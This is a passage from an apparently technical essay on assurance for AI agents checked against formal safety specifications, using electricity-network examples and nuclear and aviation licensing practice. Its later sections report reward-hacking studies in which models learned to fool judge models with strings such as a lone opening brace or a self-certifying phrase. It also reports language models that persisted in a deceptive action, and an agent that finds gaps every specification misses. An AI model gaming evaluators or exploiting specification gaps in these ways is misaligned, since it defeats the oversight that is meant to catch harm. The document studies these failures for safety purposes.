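The overlap can't exceed the smaller of the two confidence levels, which is 90% here, so combined confidence is at least 95%. It is exactly 95% when the overlap is total, as with two signed copies of a merged specification. The overlap can't be less than 85%, so combined confidence could be as high as 100%. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the different possibilities when the correlation is unknown, and investigating further if the answer changes much.

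They record independence as a side claim and multiply the combined confidence by the assessor's confidence in that claim. With 90% confidence that the two arguments are adequately diverse and independent, 99.5% becomes 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when confidence in the side claim is low, but here the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone and slightly lower than the 90% from static analysis alone. A developer following this rule could raise the stated confidence by deleting either argument.

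The law of total probability shows where the loss comes from:

P(claim) = P(claim | side claim) · P(side claim) + P(claim | not side claim) · P(not side claim)

Multiplying by the side claim keeps the first term and sets the second to zero. This gives a valid lower limit, which is sensible if the argument means nothing when the side claim is false. Another of their side claims requires engineers to measure test coverage on the compiled program instead of its source code. If they measured it on the source code, the coverage figure may be worthless. But if two arguments are not independent, the stronger one still holds, and the Fréchet bound keeps confidence at 95%.

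Filling in the second term gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99.05%. This mixture of independence and total overlap is Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound with doubts in place of failure rates, which gives 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.95% doubt. Elsewhere in their report, Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula of the same form, taken from International Atomic Energy Agency guidance. It is a weighted sum of the risk if an assurance argument is correct and the risk if it is not. In slides for a workshop on dependable computing, Strigini (2025) defends the "backup claims" that safety analyses often contain, such as a claim of 10⁻⁴ that would survive if the main claim of 10⁻⁷ proved wrong. He thinks regulators are right to like seeing them.

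Mixing is the better-justified way to treat independence between specification authors. An action that satisfies one adequate specification is safe however the other was written, so independence affects only how much doubt remains. Multiplication is appropriate for conditions without which both proofs fail, such as a correct world model and a safe fallback for the network when the verifier refuses an action.

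The mixture assumes, often wrongly, that confidence in each specification would stay the same if the teams proved to be dependent. The most likely way to discover dependence is to find that both teams relied on the same faulty manual, which would also lower confidence in each specification. Suppose overall doubt is 5% for the better specification and 10% for the other, with a 10% chance that the teams are dependent. If dependence would raise doubt in the better specification to 20% and make the two always fail together, combined confidence is about 97.7% instead of 99.05%. In the worst case, all the doubt in the better specification comes from the possibility of dependence, and combined confidence falls to 95%. It can't go lower, because the Fréchet bound holds whatever the cause. An assessor who reports a mixture should therefore also report how much doubt in each specification comes from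 sources that both teams share.

### A fixed share of common errors

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model for redundant hardware, where a flood or a bad batch of parts can disable every copy at once. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures have a common cause and affect all the components, while the rest occur independently. If each component fails with probability p, then approximately:

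P(both fail) = β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

The beta-factor model gives two specifications with 10% doubt each and a β of 10% a combined doubt of 1% + 0.81%, or 1.81%. A third team reduces this to 1.07%, and no number of further teams can bring it below 1%. This limit fits errors in the brief, since every team inherits them. The model was made for failure rates, so to use it for doubts we must again imagine the many specifications that such teams might have written.

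Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier software model that used a correlation factor, because they doubted that one number could represent a tendency that varies from input to input. Their objection also applies to β. In the example with easy and hard situations, β must be about 0.42 to reproduce the 0.25% joint error rate for two teams. With that value, the model predicts almost no improvement from a third team, whereas the difficulty function predicts that a third team would halve the rate. A value of β fitted to pairs is therefore unreliable for larger groups, and it doesn't show which situations are dangerous.

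For two specifications with 10% doubt each, the treatments compare as follows.

| Treatment | What the assessor assumes | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The teams' errors are unrelated | 1% |
| Beta factor | 10% of errors are common to both teams | 1.81% |
| Not worse than independence | 10% doubt that this holds | 1.9% |
| Difficulty of the brief | 10% chance that the brief is misleading | 3.25% |
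| Total overlap | The teams always fail together | 10% |
| Multiplying by the side claim | 90% confidence in independence | 10.9% |

The treatments that allow for partial dependence leave about 1.8 to 3.3 times as much doubt as independence would, which is still well below the 10% for a single team. The range depends on the invented inputs, and an assessor with better evidence of a shared source of error would have to move towards 10%.

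### One long specification and one short one

Two teams can write different kinds of specification. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied a pairing in which one channel is complex and the other is simple enough that it might never fail. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the system was required to have a probability of failure no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less.

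Let pA be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would ever fail. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex one does. Once the two probabilities are known, whether the simple channel has a fault tells us nothing about whether this particular demand will defeat the complex one. So:

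P(both fail on a demand) ≤ pA·pB

If the simple channel has a 5% chance of being imperfect and the complex one fails once in a thousand demands, the bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The bound contains no difficulty function or covariance, because pA concerns a single demand and pB concerns the whole life of the other channel. Dependence matters only through the assessor's beliefs, since someone who is too optimistic about one value may be so about the other. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this by estimating three parameters. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

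For the network, this suggests one comprehensive specification and one very short one. A short specification is easier to check but can still be inadequate, as the Leeds one is because it leaves out the crew. Sizewell's simple channel can be simple because shutting down the reactor is safe whatever the cause of the trouble. The equivalent for a specification is a rule strict enough to cover cases its authors never thought of, such as forbidding the agent to close any breaker onto an isolated line unless a human controller has confirmed it. That rule protects the crew without mentioning crews, but because it is so simple, it also blocks many harmless actions.

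The product here is a failure rate multiplied by a doubt, and the two aren't interchangeable. The failure rate is how often harmful actions get past the comprehensive specification, and the operator would need operating records or realistic simulation to know it. The doubt that the short specification is adequate is a separate judgement. Their product is a rate of harm, so it can't replace joint doubt in the earlier bound.

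Littlewood and Rushby also take for granted much of what is in question for GS AI. They assume that engineers have correctly identified the critical properties that both channels must protect, though they acknowledge that the documented properties may be wrong and say that an assessor must allow for this separately. Their possible evidence that the simple channel is perfect includes high confidence that its formal specification captures those properties. They also attribute a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, to a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup. Similarly, if both of the network's specifications rely on one database to say which lines have crews on them, a wrong entry can cause both to fail.

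### When more evidence lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, found that adding a second argument can lower confidence in a safety claim, whereas adding a second channel to a protection system can't make it more likely to miss a demand. They modelled a safety case with two legs, one based on testing and one on formal verification, as a network of conditional probabilities that could be analysed algebraically. The legs share a source of doubt, because a mistake in the specification undermines the verification and also makes a fault more likely in the test oracle, which judges whether each test result is right.

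In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt that the system meets its target, and together they leave 4.5%. If the legs were independent, the remaining doubt would be 1.4%, the product of the two doubts. The second leg therefore removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt, but leaves about three times as much as independence would predict. They note that sometimes two legs differ only in the people involved. They consider this plausible where there is little hard evidence and the case rests on expert judgement, since different teams "might provide some protection against identical human mistakes".

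In another example, confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand starts at 80%. Just over 10,000 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%, and successful verification alone would raise it to 96.6%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding successful verification to the tests lowers confidence.

This happens because, in the model, any system is assumed to pass verification against an incorrect specification, while an imperfect system seldom passes against a correct one. A pass is therefore partly evidence that the specification is wrong. In this example, doubt about the specification rises from 0.03% to nearly 4% after verification succeeds, and a system built to a wrong specification is more likely to be unsafe. Littlewood and Wright accept that some of the input values look unrealistic and leave open whether real experts' beliefs would ever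 produce this effect.

The same thing could happen with a second proof about the network. As long as refusals are safe, enforcing the Bristol specification as well as the Leeds one can't make the network more dangerous. But if the second proof is surprisingly easy, the assessor may suspect that both specifications have missing clauses. Before claiming any reduction in doubt, the operator can check for missing clauses by testing whether each specification rejects a set of actions already known to be harmful.

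## The case for using it to find errors but claiming no number

Every discount for correlated mistakes needs an input describing how the two teams' errors are related. Many people who license safety-critical software doubt that anyone can supply that input for a particular pair of teams. They still think the operator of the electricity network should hire both Leeds and Bristol, compare the two specifications, correct the mistakes this reveals and perhaps enforce both. But they think the safety case should not put a number on how much any of this reduces doubt.

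This view comes from nuclear and aviation practice, where the independently developed products are usually programs or whole protection systems, so applying it to specifications for AI is an inference.

### Why an average does not settle one case

Suppose that across many past projects, when one team's specification was inadequate, the second team's was also inadequate 40% of the time. That risk might have been near 40% on every project, or it might have been 5% on half of them and 75% on the other half. An operator could still use the 40% figure if its teams were drawn at random from those projects. But the Leeds and Bristol teams share a client, a brief and probably a set of national standards, and nobody knows which past projects they resemble.

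The alternative is to measure the pair directly. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that research had found no simple way to cap the correlation between two channels' failures. They show how an assessor could learn about this correlation from tests that record each channel's failures separately. In their example, one channel is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and the other once in 2,000. During 10,000 test demands, they fail 10 and 5 times, never together.

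How much these tests prove depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who considered every possible joint failure rate equally likely could be 95% sure before the tests that the rate was below 4.75 in 10,000, and afterwards that it was below 1.8 in 10,000. For an assessor whose initial beliefs clustered around the middle of the range, the same tests lower the 95% limit only from 3.35 to 2.69 in 10,000.

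Tests without failures can count slightly against the pair. If neither channel fails during the tests, the first assessor's limit rises from 4.75 to 4.85. Given the channels' known failure rates, failures that coincide affect fewer demands, which makes a test run without failures slightly more likely.

The method needs counts of the demands on which both channels failed, only the first failed, only the second failed, and neither failed. Comparing two specifications gives only the second and third of these counts, because the solver finds no difference when both specifications omit the same thing. The comparison can therefore reveal many errors, but it doesn't provide the count of shared failures, on which joint doubt depends.

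### What nuclear regulators allow

*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. Their list of good practice for diverse systems includes independent teams for "specifying, decomposing and deriving requirements", which is close to author redundancy. But they write that there is "no precise way of confirming" how far separate development reduces failures. They expect arguments from good engineering practice, backed by conservative assumptions and examination of extreme cases.

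Their rules do not let developers use diversity to make up for weak components. A channel is unacceptable if nobody has assured that its own requirements are complete, correct, consistent and unambiguous. A developer may not combine four systems that each fail one time in ten and claim one failure in 10,000 demands. By the same standard, the Leeds specification would be unacceptable without the crew rule, even though joint enforcement would have protected the crew.

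The task force recommends dissimilar methods at every stage of development for a claim of very high reliability. Wherever the methods are the same, it says the claim should be "down rated", but it gives no scale for doing so. It emphasizes functional diversity, in which the two systems detect the same danger by different signs, such as temperature in one and pressure in the other. On the network, one specification could check the permit records for crews while the other checks whether the line's earthing switch is closed, so a wrong entry in the records would affect only one of them.

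The United Kingdom's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses numbers mainly as limits. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ as the best claim ONR considers justifiable for a single computer-based safety system. Whether a developer can show that two complex computer-based systems are independent enough to multiply their failure probabilities "remains an open question despite significant research". Where a plant needs better than 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material, ONR expects the second system to be simple hardware. It may accept two computer-based systems as a special case after detailed analysis.

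### Sizewell B

The expectation of simple hardware follows the pattern of Sizewell B, whose two protection systems together had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. According to ONR, the typical figures were 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary, which multiply to 10⁻⁷. The justification relied on the secondary being simple hardware, so the regulator accepted multiplying the two figures, but not for two systems that both ran complex software.

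The primary system's software needed its own two-part argument. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records a minister telling Parliament in 1991 that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's operation without an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate wanted a demonstration of excellent production and an independent assessment of the design. ONR still uses this structure, in which the developer shows that it built the system well and a team independent of the suppliers searches the finished product for faults.

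Like ARIA's red team, these assessors examine a product without writing a second one, but their results can be used in the same way as a comparison of specifications. ONR warns that if independent checks find many faults, the quality of production is in doubt. Similarly, if the solver finds thirty mistakes in the Leeds and Bristol texts, the operator should correct all thirty and ask what other mistakes the process that produced the texts may have left in them. The operator can therefore use the comparison in the safety case without giving a figure for independence.

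The failure probabilities of two protection systems cannot safely be multiplied, even when the second system is simple. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) considers a plant like Sizewell B, with software in one protection system and only hardware in the other. The software might fail on the same kinds of demand that strain the hardware.

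Suppose 1% of demands put the hardware under such stress that it fails once in a hundred times, while on the rest it fails once in 100,000. Its average is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the software fails on 10⁻³ of all demands, the product is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. But if all the software's failures fall on the stressful demands, it fails on a tenth of them, and the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵. That is about 90 times the product. (These figures are invented, and leave out hardware faults in the software-based system.)

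Bishop and colleagues use this worst case as a safe upper limit, which gives a usable number without assuming independence. They can calculate it because engineers can estimate how hardware failure varies between kinds of demand, but there is no comparable knowledge about two long specifications.

A simple second system doesn't make up for a weak first one either. ONR judged that a hardware-based secondary platform gave adequate diversity in the UK HPR1000, a reactor design proposed for Britain. It also reported significant shortfalls in the evidence of production excellence for another platform, FirmSys, and a programme of work to address them.

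### Aviation gives credit in levels

Aircraft developers follow DO-178C, guidance on airborne software published in December 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* recognises it as one acceptable route to approval in Europe. The section list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that DO-178C covers "multiple-version dissimilar software" as a choice of system architecture. Its section on alternative methods covers both the verification of such software and software reliability models.

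Developers get credit for dissimilarity through ARP4754A, a companion guideline for whole aircraft systems. It assigns each item a development assurance level from A, the most demanding, to E. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) reproduces a simplified extract, in which a single item must meet level A if a failure would be catastrophic. With two independent items, the developer may build one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. Adding the second item thus reduces the work required, and the reduction is expressed as a level, not a probability. This is more generous than the nuclear task force's rule that diversity cannot make up for weaker evidence about a component.

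Pothon, an aviation software consultant, asks whether the same trade should apply to tools, such as two programs that separately generate source code from one design. He thinks it can't simply carry over, because two dissimilar flight programs are both installed in the aircraft, whereas only one of the two generated source codes is used and the other serves as a check on it. In his main example, the second generator and a comparison program earn verification credit only for the checks they actually perform on the first generator's output. The subject was so contentious that an aviation software forum couldn't agree on a paper about it.

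The distinction also applies to the two uses of a second specification. A second specification that the verifier enforces is like a second program on board. If it is instead merged into another specification, it has only helped to check the one that remains, and it should get credit only for that check.

### Comparing descriptions at Darlington

Canada's nuclear regulator had to decide in the late 1980s whether to license the Darlington power station, whose two shutdown systems were the country's first nuclear safety systems to rely on software. The systems had different designs to reduce errors common to both. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* gives their sizes as 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal. The software was finished and tested, but its requirements documents lacked detail.

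The regulator turned to David Parnas, a computer scientist. *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, 2011) describes the procedure he proposed for each system. The plant's owner and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a precise mathematical description of the required behaviour, using existing documents and expert knowledge. A team of analysts worked from the code and wrote tables showing what each subprogram did to its inputs. Another team, completely independent of the analysts, compared the tables with the description and investigated whether each mathematical difference changed the system's behaviour. An independent consultant then moderated a joint review of the results with the regulator.

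The regulator was satisfied that the systems would operate correctly and safely, and granted a conditional licence in 1990. It prohibited changes to the software, because evaluating a change might have meant repeating the whole exercise, and it required a redesign that would be easier to maintain. Wassyng and colleagues report no failure probability derived from the comparison. Both shutdown systems went through the procedure, so the regulator did not accept the second as a substitute for verifying the first.

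Darlington is good evidence that comparing formal descriptions can support a licensing decision. It is weaker evidence about author redundancy, because one description set out what the software should do and the other set out what it did. Agreement between them showed only that the code matched the stated requirements. The experts who filled gaps in the old documents were the main protection against a hazard missing from both descriptions.

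When the owner later redesigned the software, the regulator checked it by tracing a slice of the finished product through the documents. The developers couldn't predict which slice the regulator would choose. A regulator could check the network's specifications in the same way, by picking one hazard after both teams have finished and asking each team to show which clauses deal with it.

### The 2026 exchange over AI-written versions

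Engineers on the System Safety mailing list took up the question again in June 2026, after AI had made extra versions of a program easy to produce. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, Jones (2026) cited a paper in which AI produced five implementations of one 23,000-line specification. He concluded that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification.

Martyn Thomas replied that the paper did not claim high dependability. People taught in similar ways make similar oversights, and he thought several language models might share weaknesses for a similar reason. He wanted more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications.

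Steve Tockey said that correctness had always depended on the specification. He recalled that many of the common defects in an earlier experiment with human programmers involved boundary cases that the specification did not cover. He also saw no reason for models trained on existing code to avoid its usual defects. Jones answered that models trained mainly on texts from different cultures, such as Chinese and American, would have less in common, as would programs written in different languages.

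In *Reliability via N-version programming*, posted on his blog Shape of Code on 21 June 2026, Jones discussed a repeat of the 1986 Knight–Leveson experiment that used AI coding agents instead of students. Like the students' programs, the agents' programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Jones added that people often blame the shared specification when programs make the same mistakes, but he knew of no published study of this.

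On the same day, Les Chambers imagined people writing only the opening statement of a system's purpose, while "a gaggle of independent AIs" reviewed every specification below it. Thomas's caution applies more strongly to that arrangement, because no person would be looking for errors the AIs share.

### The figure behind a refusal

Those who favour a discount reply that a regulator still has to decide. Suppose the regulator has 10% doubt in each specification and will license the network's agent only if its doubt about the two together is at most 3%. If it grants the licence because there are two specifications, it has accepted that, if the Leeds one is inadequate, the chance that the Bristol one is too is at most 30%. Nobody can challenge that figure because it hasn't been written down. Littlewood and colleagues defend their own method partly on the grounds that it "(rightly) compels us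 to state the assumptions that we bring to the problem".

Existing rules contain such judgements. Where a rule normally allows no claim better than 10⁻⁴ for two computer-based systems together, the second system gets no credit beyond that limit, as though the two always failed together. An exception made after special analysis gives it some credit, but the rule doesn't specify how much. Aviation's rule that two level B items can replace one level A item also depends on a judgement about shared errors. NASA researchers, in work for the FAA, found it worthwhile to write out the assurance argument that DO-178C contains or implies. ONR cites Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound as key research on the open question.

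A regulator can avoid relying on an unstated figure for independence by requiring each specification to be convincing on its own. The second specification then adds a safety margin, but the regulator explicitly gives it no credit. This is roughly the nuclear task force's position, and it works where a single specification can be good enough. A comprehensive specification for an AI system may never be. The regulator would then have to refuse the system or require something like Sizewell's simple hardware, such as a short rule strict enough to trust on its own. If it approves two specifications together when it would have rejected either one alone, it is relying on their independence and should state how much.

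Writing down a joint doubt of 1.9% has its own danger, because someone can use the figure in a risk calculation for the whole network and leave the guess about independence behind it in an appendix. But others can also challenge a stated figure, as Littlewood and Povyakalo challenged the licensing engineers' claim of 10⁻⁶.

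## The case that the decisive errors are shared by every author

Some sceptics think the errors that would let an AI system do serious harm are mostly ones that every author makes, because the authors all work from the same knowledge. They accept that separate teams also make different mistakes, and that a second specification catches many of these. But they add that a capable system will search for plans, and its search may lead to the few that every specification wrongly permits.

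Critics of GS AI have made parts of this case against specifications and world models in general. Applying their arguments to specifications written by several independent authors is an inference.

### What every author inherits

The Leeds and Bristol teams write separately, but the operator gives both the same documents: a list of known hazards, requirements in ordinary English, and a world model whose variables every specification must use. Bristol could write its crew rule only because the world model has a variable for work permits. If the model had contained only voltages, currents and breaker positions, an engineer who remembered the crews could not have included them in the specification.

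Suppose the operator compiled the hazard list before households began installing batteries that can feed power back into the network, and the agent can control these batteries. While a line is isolated for maintenance, the agent proposes that the batteries along the line supply the homes there. This satisfies both specifications, including the crew rule, because no breaker closes and voltages and currents stay within their limits. But it makes the line live while the crew is working on it. A third team with the same documents would probably write a specification that permits it too.

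Mathematicians who translate published theorems into formal language run into the same problem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems that people formalised and reviewed before AI models audited the results. The audit found mistakes by the formalisers in 11 cases. In another 7, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. A second formaliser who followed the paper faithfully would have copied the omission.

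Several authors can sometimes expose a fault in their common source. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of formally stated open problems, reports that repeated attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978 led mathematicians to see that the original wording needed several extra conditions. But mathematicians have an advantage over the network's engineers, because a counterexample can show that a statement is false whatever its author meant. Nothing in the network's documents conflicts with the omission of the rule about batteries.

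Agreement between authors can't reveal such an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for a panel of AI judges that score responses to a question. They write judge j's score for a response as:

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

Here q is the response's true quality, bⱼ is the judge's constant bias on that question, and eⱼ is its error on that response. If any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero is added to q and subtracted from every eⱼ, all the scores stay the same. The same scores therefore fit a world in which the judges are right and one in which they are all wrong by h. No calculation from the scores, including any measure of disagreement, can distinguish the two without outside evidence or a further assumption. Similarly, two specifications that never mention batteries would contain the same text whether batteries were harmless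 or lethal.

### Critics of guaranteed safe AI and the reply

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says of the GS AI framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches a reality he describes as "partially unknown". He criticizes a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove each sequence safe for humans, even though biologists don't know what much of human RNA does.

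A second team doesn't solve this problem, because it can't write rules about undiscovered biology either. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't, though people leave things out of those lists too.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that if an agent's possible world models all exclude the truth, a policy can pass GS AI's verifier "while remaining objectively catastrophic". In one experiment, language models chose repeatedly between an honest action worth 10 points and a deceptive one that gained 100 points if it succeeded and lost 100 if it was detected. Deception has the higher expected score only if the chance of detection is below 45%. Prompts led some models to assume that the chance was at most about 10%. Those models kept deceiving almost every time, even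 as the true chance approached certainty and failures accumulated in their records.

This illustrates a risk for the network's engineers, who may interpret new evidence only in terms of the possibilities their model already contains. It was not a test of GS AI, whose world model can be a separate document that people audit rather than a set of beliefs inside the agent.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that others can inspect them. This is a fair defence of GS AI against its rivals, but inspection doesn't help with a hazard that the inspectors haven't thought of either.

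They also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that a world in which it can do so must be predictable enough to model. A sceptic can accept this and become more worried, because it implies that somebody could build an adequate model, not that the specification authors have one. An AI system that understood home batteries better than either team would be well placed to find what their models leave out.

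### Why a search changes the arithmetic

The failure rates in the earlier calculations are averages over the situations that arise in use. An agent that plans, however, compares many possible plans and proposes the one that scores best on its objective. If a harmful plan scores well and every specification permits it, the agent may choose it, however rarely it would come up by chance. The operator then needs to know whether there is any situation that every specification mishandles.

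Suppose there are 200 situations in which some action would be harmful, and each author independently misses each one with probability 0.5. In ordinary use, each situation arises once in 100,000 requests. One author misses 100 situations on average, so the verifier wrongly approves about one request in 1,000. Five authors all miss a given situation with probability 0.5⁵, so they all miss the same 6.25 situations on average, and the verifier wrongly approves about one request in 16,000, a sixteenth of the rate with one author.

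But the chance that at least one shared gap remains is:

1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)²⁰⁰ = 99.8%

If the agent reliably finds any gap that exists, five authors give almost no more protection than one. It takes 15 authors to bring the chance of a gap below 1%. The last column of the table shows the same example, except that ten of the 200 hazards are missing from the shared documents and every author misses them.

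| Authors | Average number of shared gaps | Chance of at least one | Average number if every author misses ten hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | almost 100% | 105 |
| 2 | 50 | almost 100% | 57.5 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 99.8% | 15.9 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 10.2 |
| 15 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 10.0 |

With those ten hazards, the chance of a shared gap is 100% for any number of authors. A single hazard that is hard to foresee can be nearly as damaging. If each author has a 95% chance of missing it, it takes 90 authors to bring the chance that all of them miss it below 1%. Yet replacing one of the original 200 situations with this hazard would raise an author's average miss rate only from 50% to 50.2%. The difficulty function captures this variation, but an average over ordinary use gives hard cases little weight, whereas a search can target them directly.

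The bound on joint doubt can also be very pessimistic. In this example, the joint doubt with 15 authors is still practically 100%, although their specifications together leave a gap only 0.6% of the time. For long specifications, an assessor would have to estimate the chance of a shared gap directly.

### How good the search has to be

A gap does no harm if the search never reaches it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured what makes a loophole reachable. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when another model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or the words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the small model to produce 14 such patterns at controlled rates, then trained it against one of seven judges.

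They predicted that the first pattern to take over would be the one with the highest "exposure", the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

exposure = responses per step × rate at which the model produces the pattern × rate at which the judge accepts it

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the model produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts half the time has an exposure of 2.56, the expected number of accepted responses per step with that pattern. A loophole took over in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first to take over in only six. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. Before the fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 responses matched any of the patterns, and models without the added patterns exploited no loopholes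 in 300 steps.

A weak search can therefore fail to exploit a real gap, and the average rate remains a reasonable guide. But relying on this means relying on how the agent searches, and GS AI's guarantee was supposed to hold even if the agent is a black box. An agent that can reason about the network could also find the battery plan without trial and error.

Closing one gap may simply lead training to exploit another. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and training exploited a different pattern each time.

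AI theorem provers already find gaps in this way. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that one of them, Aristotle, resolved the formal version of Erdős Problem 124 with a trivial proof. That version was weaker than the question Erdős meant to ask, and nobody had noticed until then. Finding the gap required no bad intent, because the system's task was to prove the statement as written.

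The collection in *Formal Conjectures* puts this to use. Its maintainers periodically run AI provers on the statements and revise any that turn out to be faulty. Review without such a search can miss errors. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalise statistical learning theory, three wrong statements survived several rounds of AI review until people constructed counterexamples. The operator could likewise set a planner to attack both specifications in simulation before deployment. But if engineers built the simulator from the same world model, it would show the batteries supplying the homes and nobody hurt.

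### Systems trained against several judges

In the closest experiments to a search against redundant specifications, researchers trained language models with several reward models. A reward model is a neural network that scores outputs, usually after learning from people's preferences. Training can raise the score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of improving the output, a problem called reward hacking. Using several reward models should help if their errors differ.

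An early test had mixed results. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used reward models to pick the best of many summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare each pick with an ordinary summary. The larger model rated the pick above the ordinary summary 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made it. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of five models that shared their initial training and differed only in the final stage, and to 90% for an ensemble of five whose initial training was separate.

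Eisenstein and colleagues also identified five exploits that survived. The share of an assistant's answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source, while a model trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them. All five members rewarded these changes. The members had learned from the same preference data, and they made errors in the same direction when training pushed the outputs far from it.

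In a more recent experiment, using judges from different model families did not remove the problem. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics by asking a judge whether each answer was correct. When the model judged itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

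Adding information from outside the panel worked. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the true answer in 1% of its evaluations, accuracy declined only slightly, and at 10% it stayed stable. This fits Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error.

Ensembles still have measurable benefits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging more reward models, such as those from separate training runs, reduces the harm from optimising an imperfect reward. Afrin and Shihab give a formula for the part that averaging can't remove. If J judges' errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is:

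σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more judges can never reduce it by more than 50%. In one of their audits, a panel of four real judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another, judges chose the best of 32 answers from a weak model. Five judges together picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single judge did, and their scores overstated quality by less.

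These experiments mostly average the scores, whereas joint enforcement gives every author a veto, and the difference could be large. One of Lyu and colleagues' judges accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while another, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4%. A reward that required both to accept would have nearly closed all 14 loopholes, because the two can't jointly accept a pattern more often than xVerify does alone. But a veto can't block an error that every author accepts, and every reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles favoured the exploits that survived.

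The experiments show that an optimiser can find errors shared by a whole panel of reward models without being directed to them. But reward models learn their standards from data, so these results can't be used to estimate how often teams of engineers would leave the same rule out of a written specification.

### Specifications that relieve the pressure

Dalrymple and colleagues restrict safety specifications to ones that a system could, at least in principle, satisfy completely. They do this to "relieve optimisation pressure". Under an open-ended reward, a more extreme output always scores higher, but a system that is required to keep voltages within limits gains nothing further once it has done so.

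Lyu and colleagues' runs test this idea because their judges only accept or reject, and a correct answer can earn the full reward. A loophole took over in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the starting model usually solved, and in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems, which it solved once or twice in eight attempts. A bounded specification seems to reduce the pressure to exploit loopholes where the system can satisfy the specification honestly, but much less where it can't.

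On the network, much of the pressure would come from the agent's objective, which might be to supply as many customers as possible at the lowest cost. Many safe plans score well on a quiet day, but after several faults at once hardly any may do so, and the best remaining plan is more likely to exploit a gap. Enforcing all the specifications together can make this worse, because each extra one also rules out some safe plans. The operator could also bound the objective by having the agent stop at the first plan that supplies every essential customer.

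### Forbidding whatever nobody has studied

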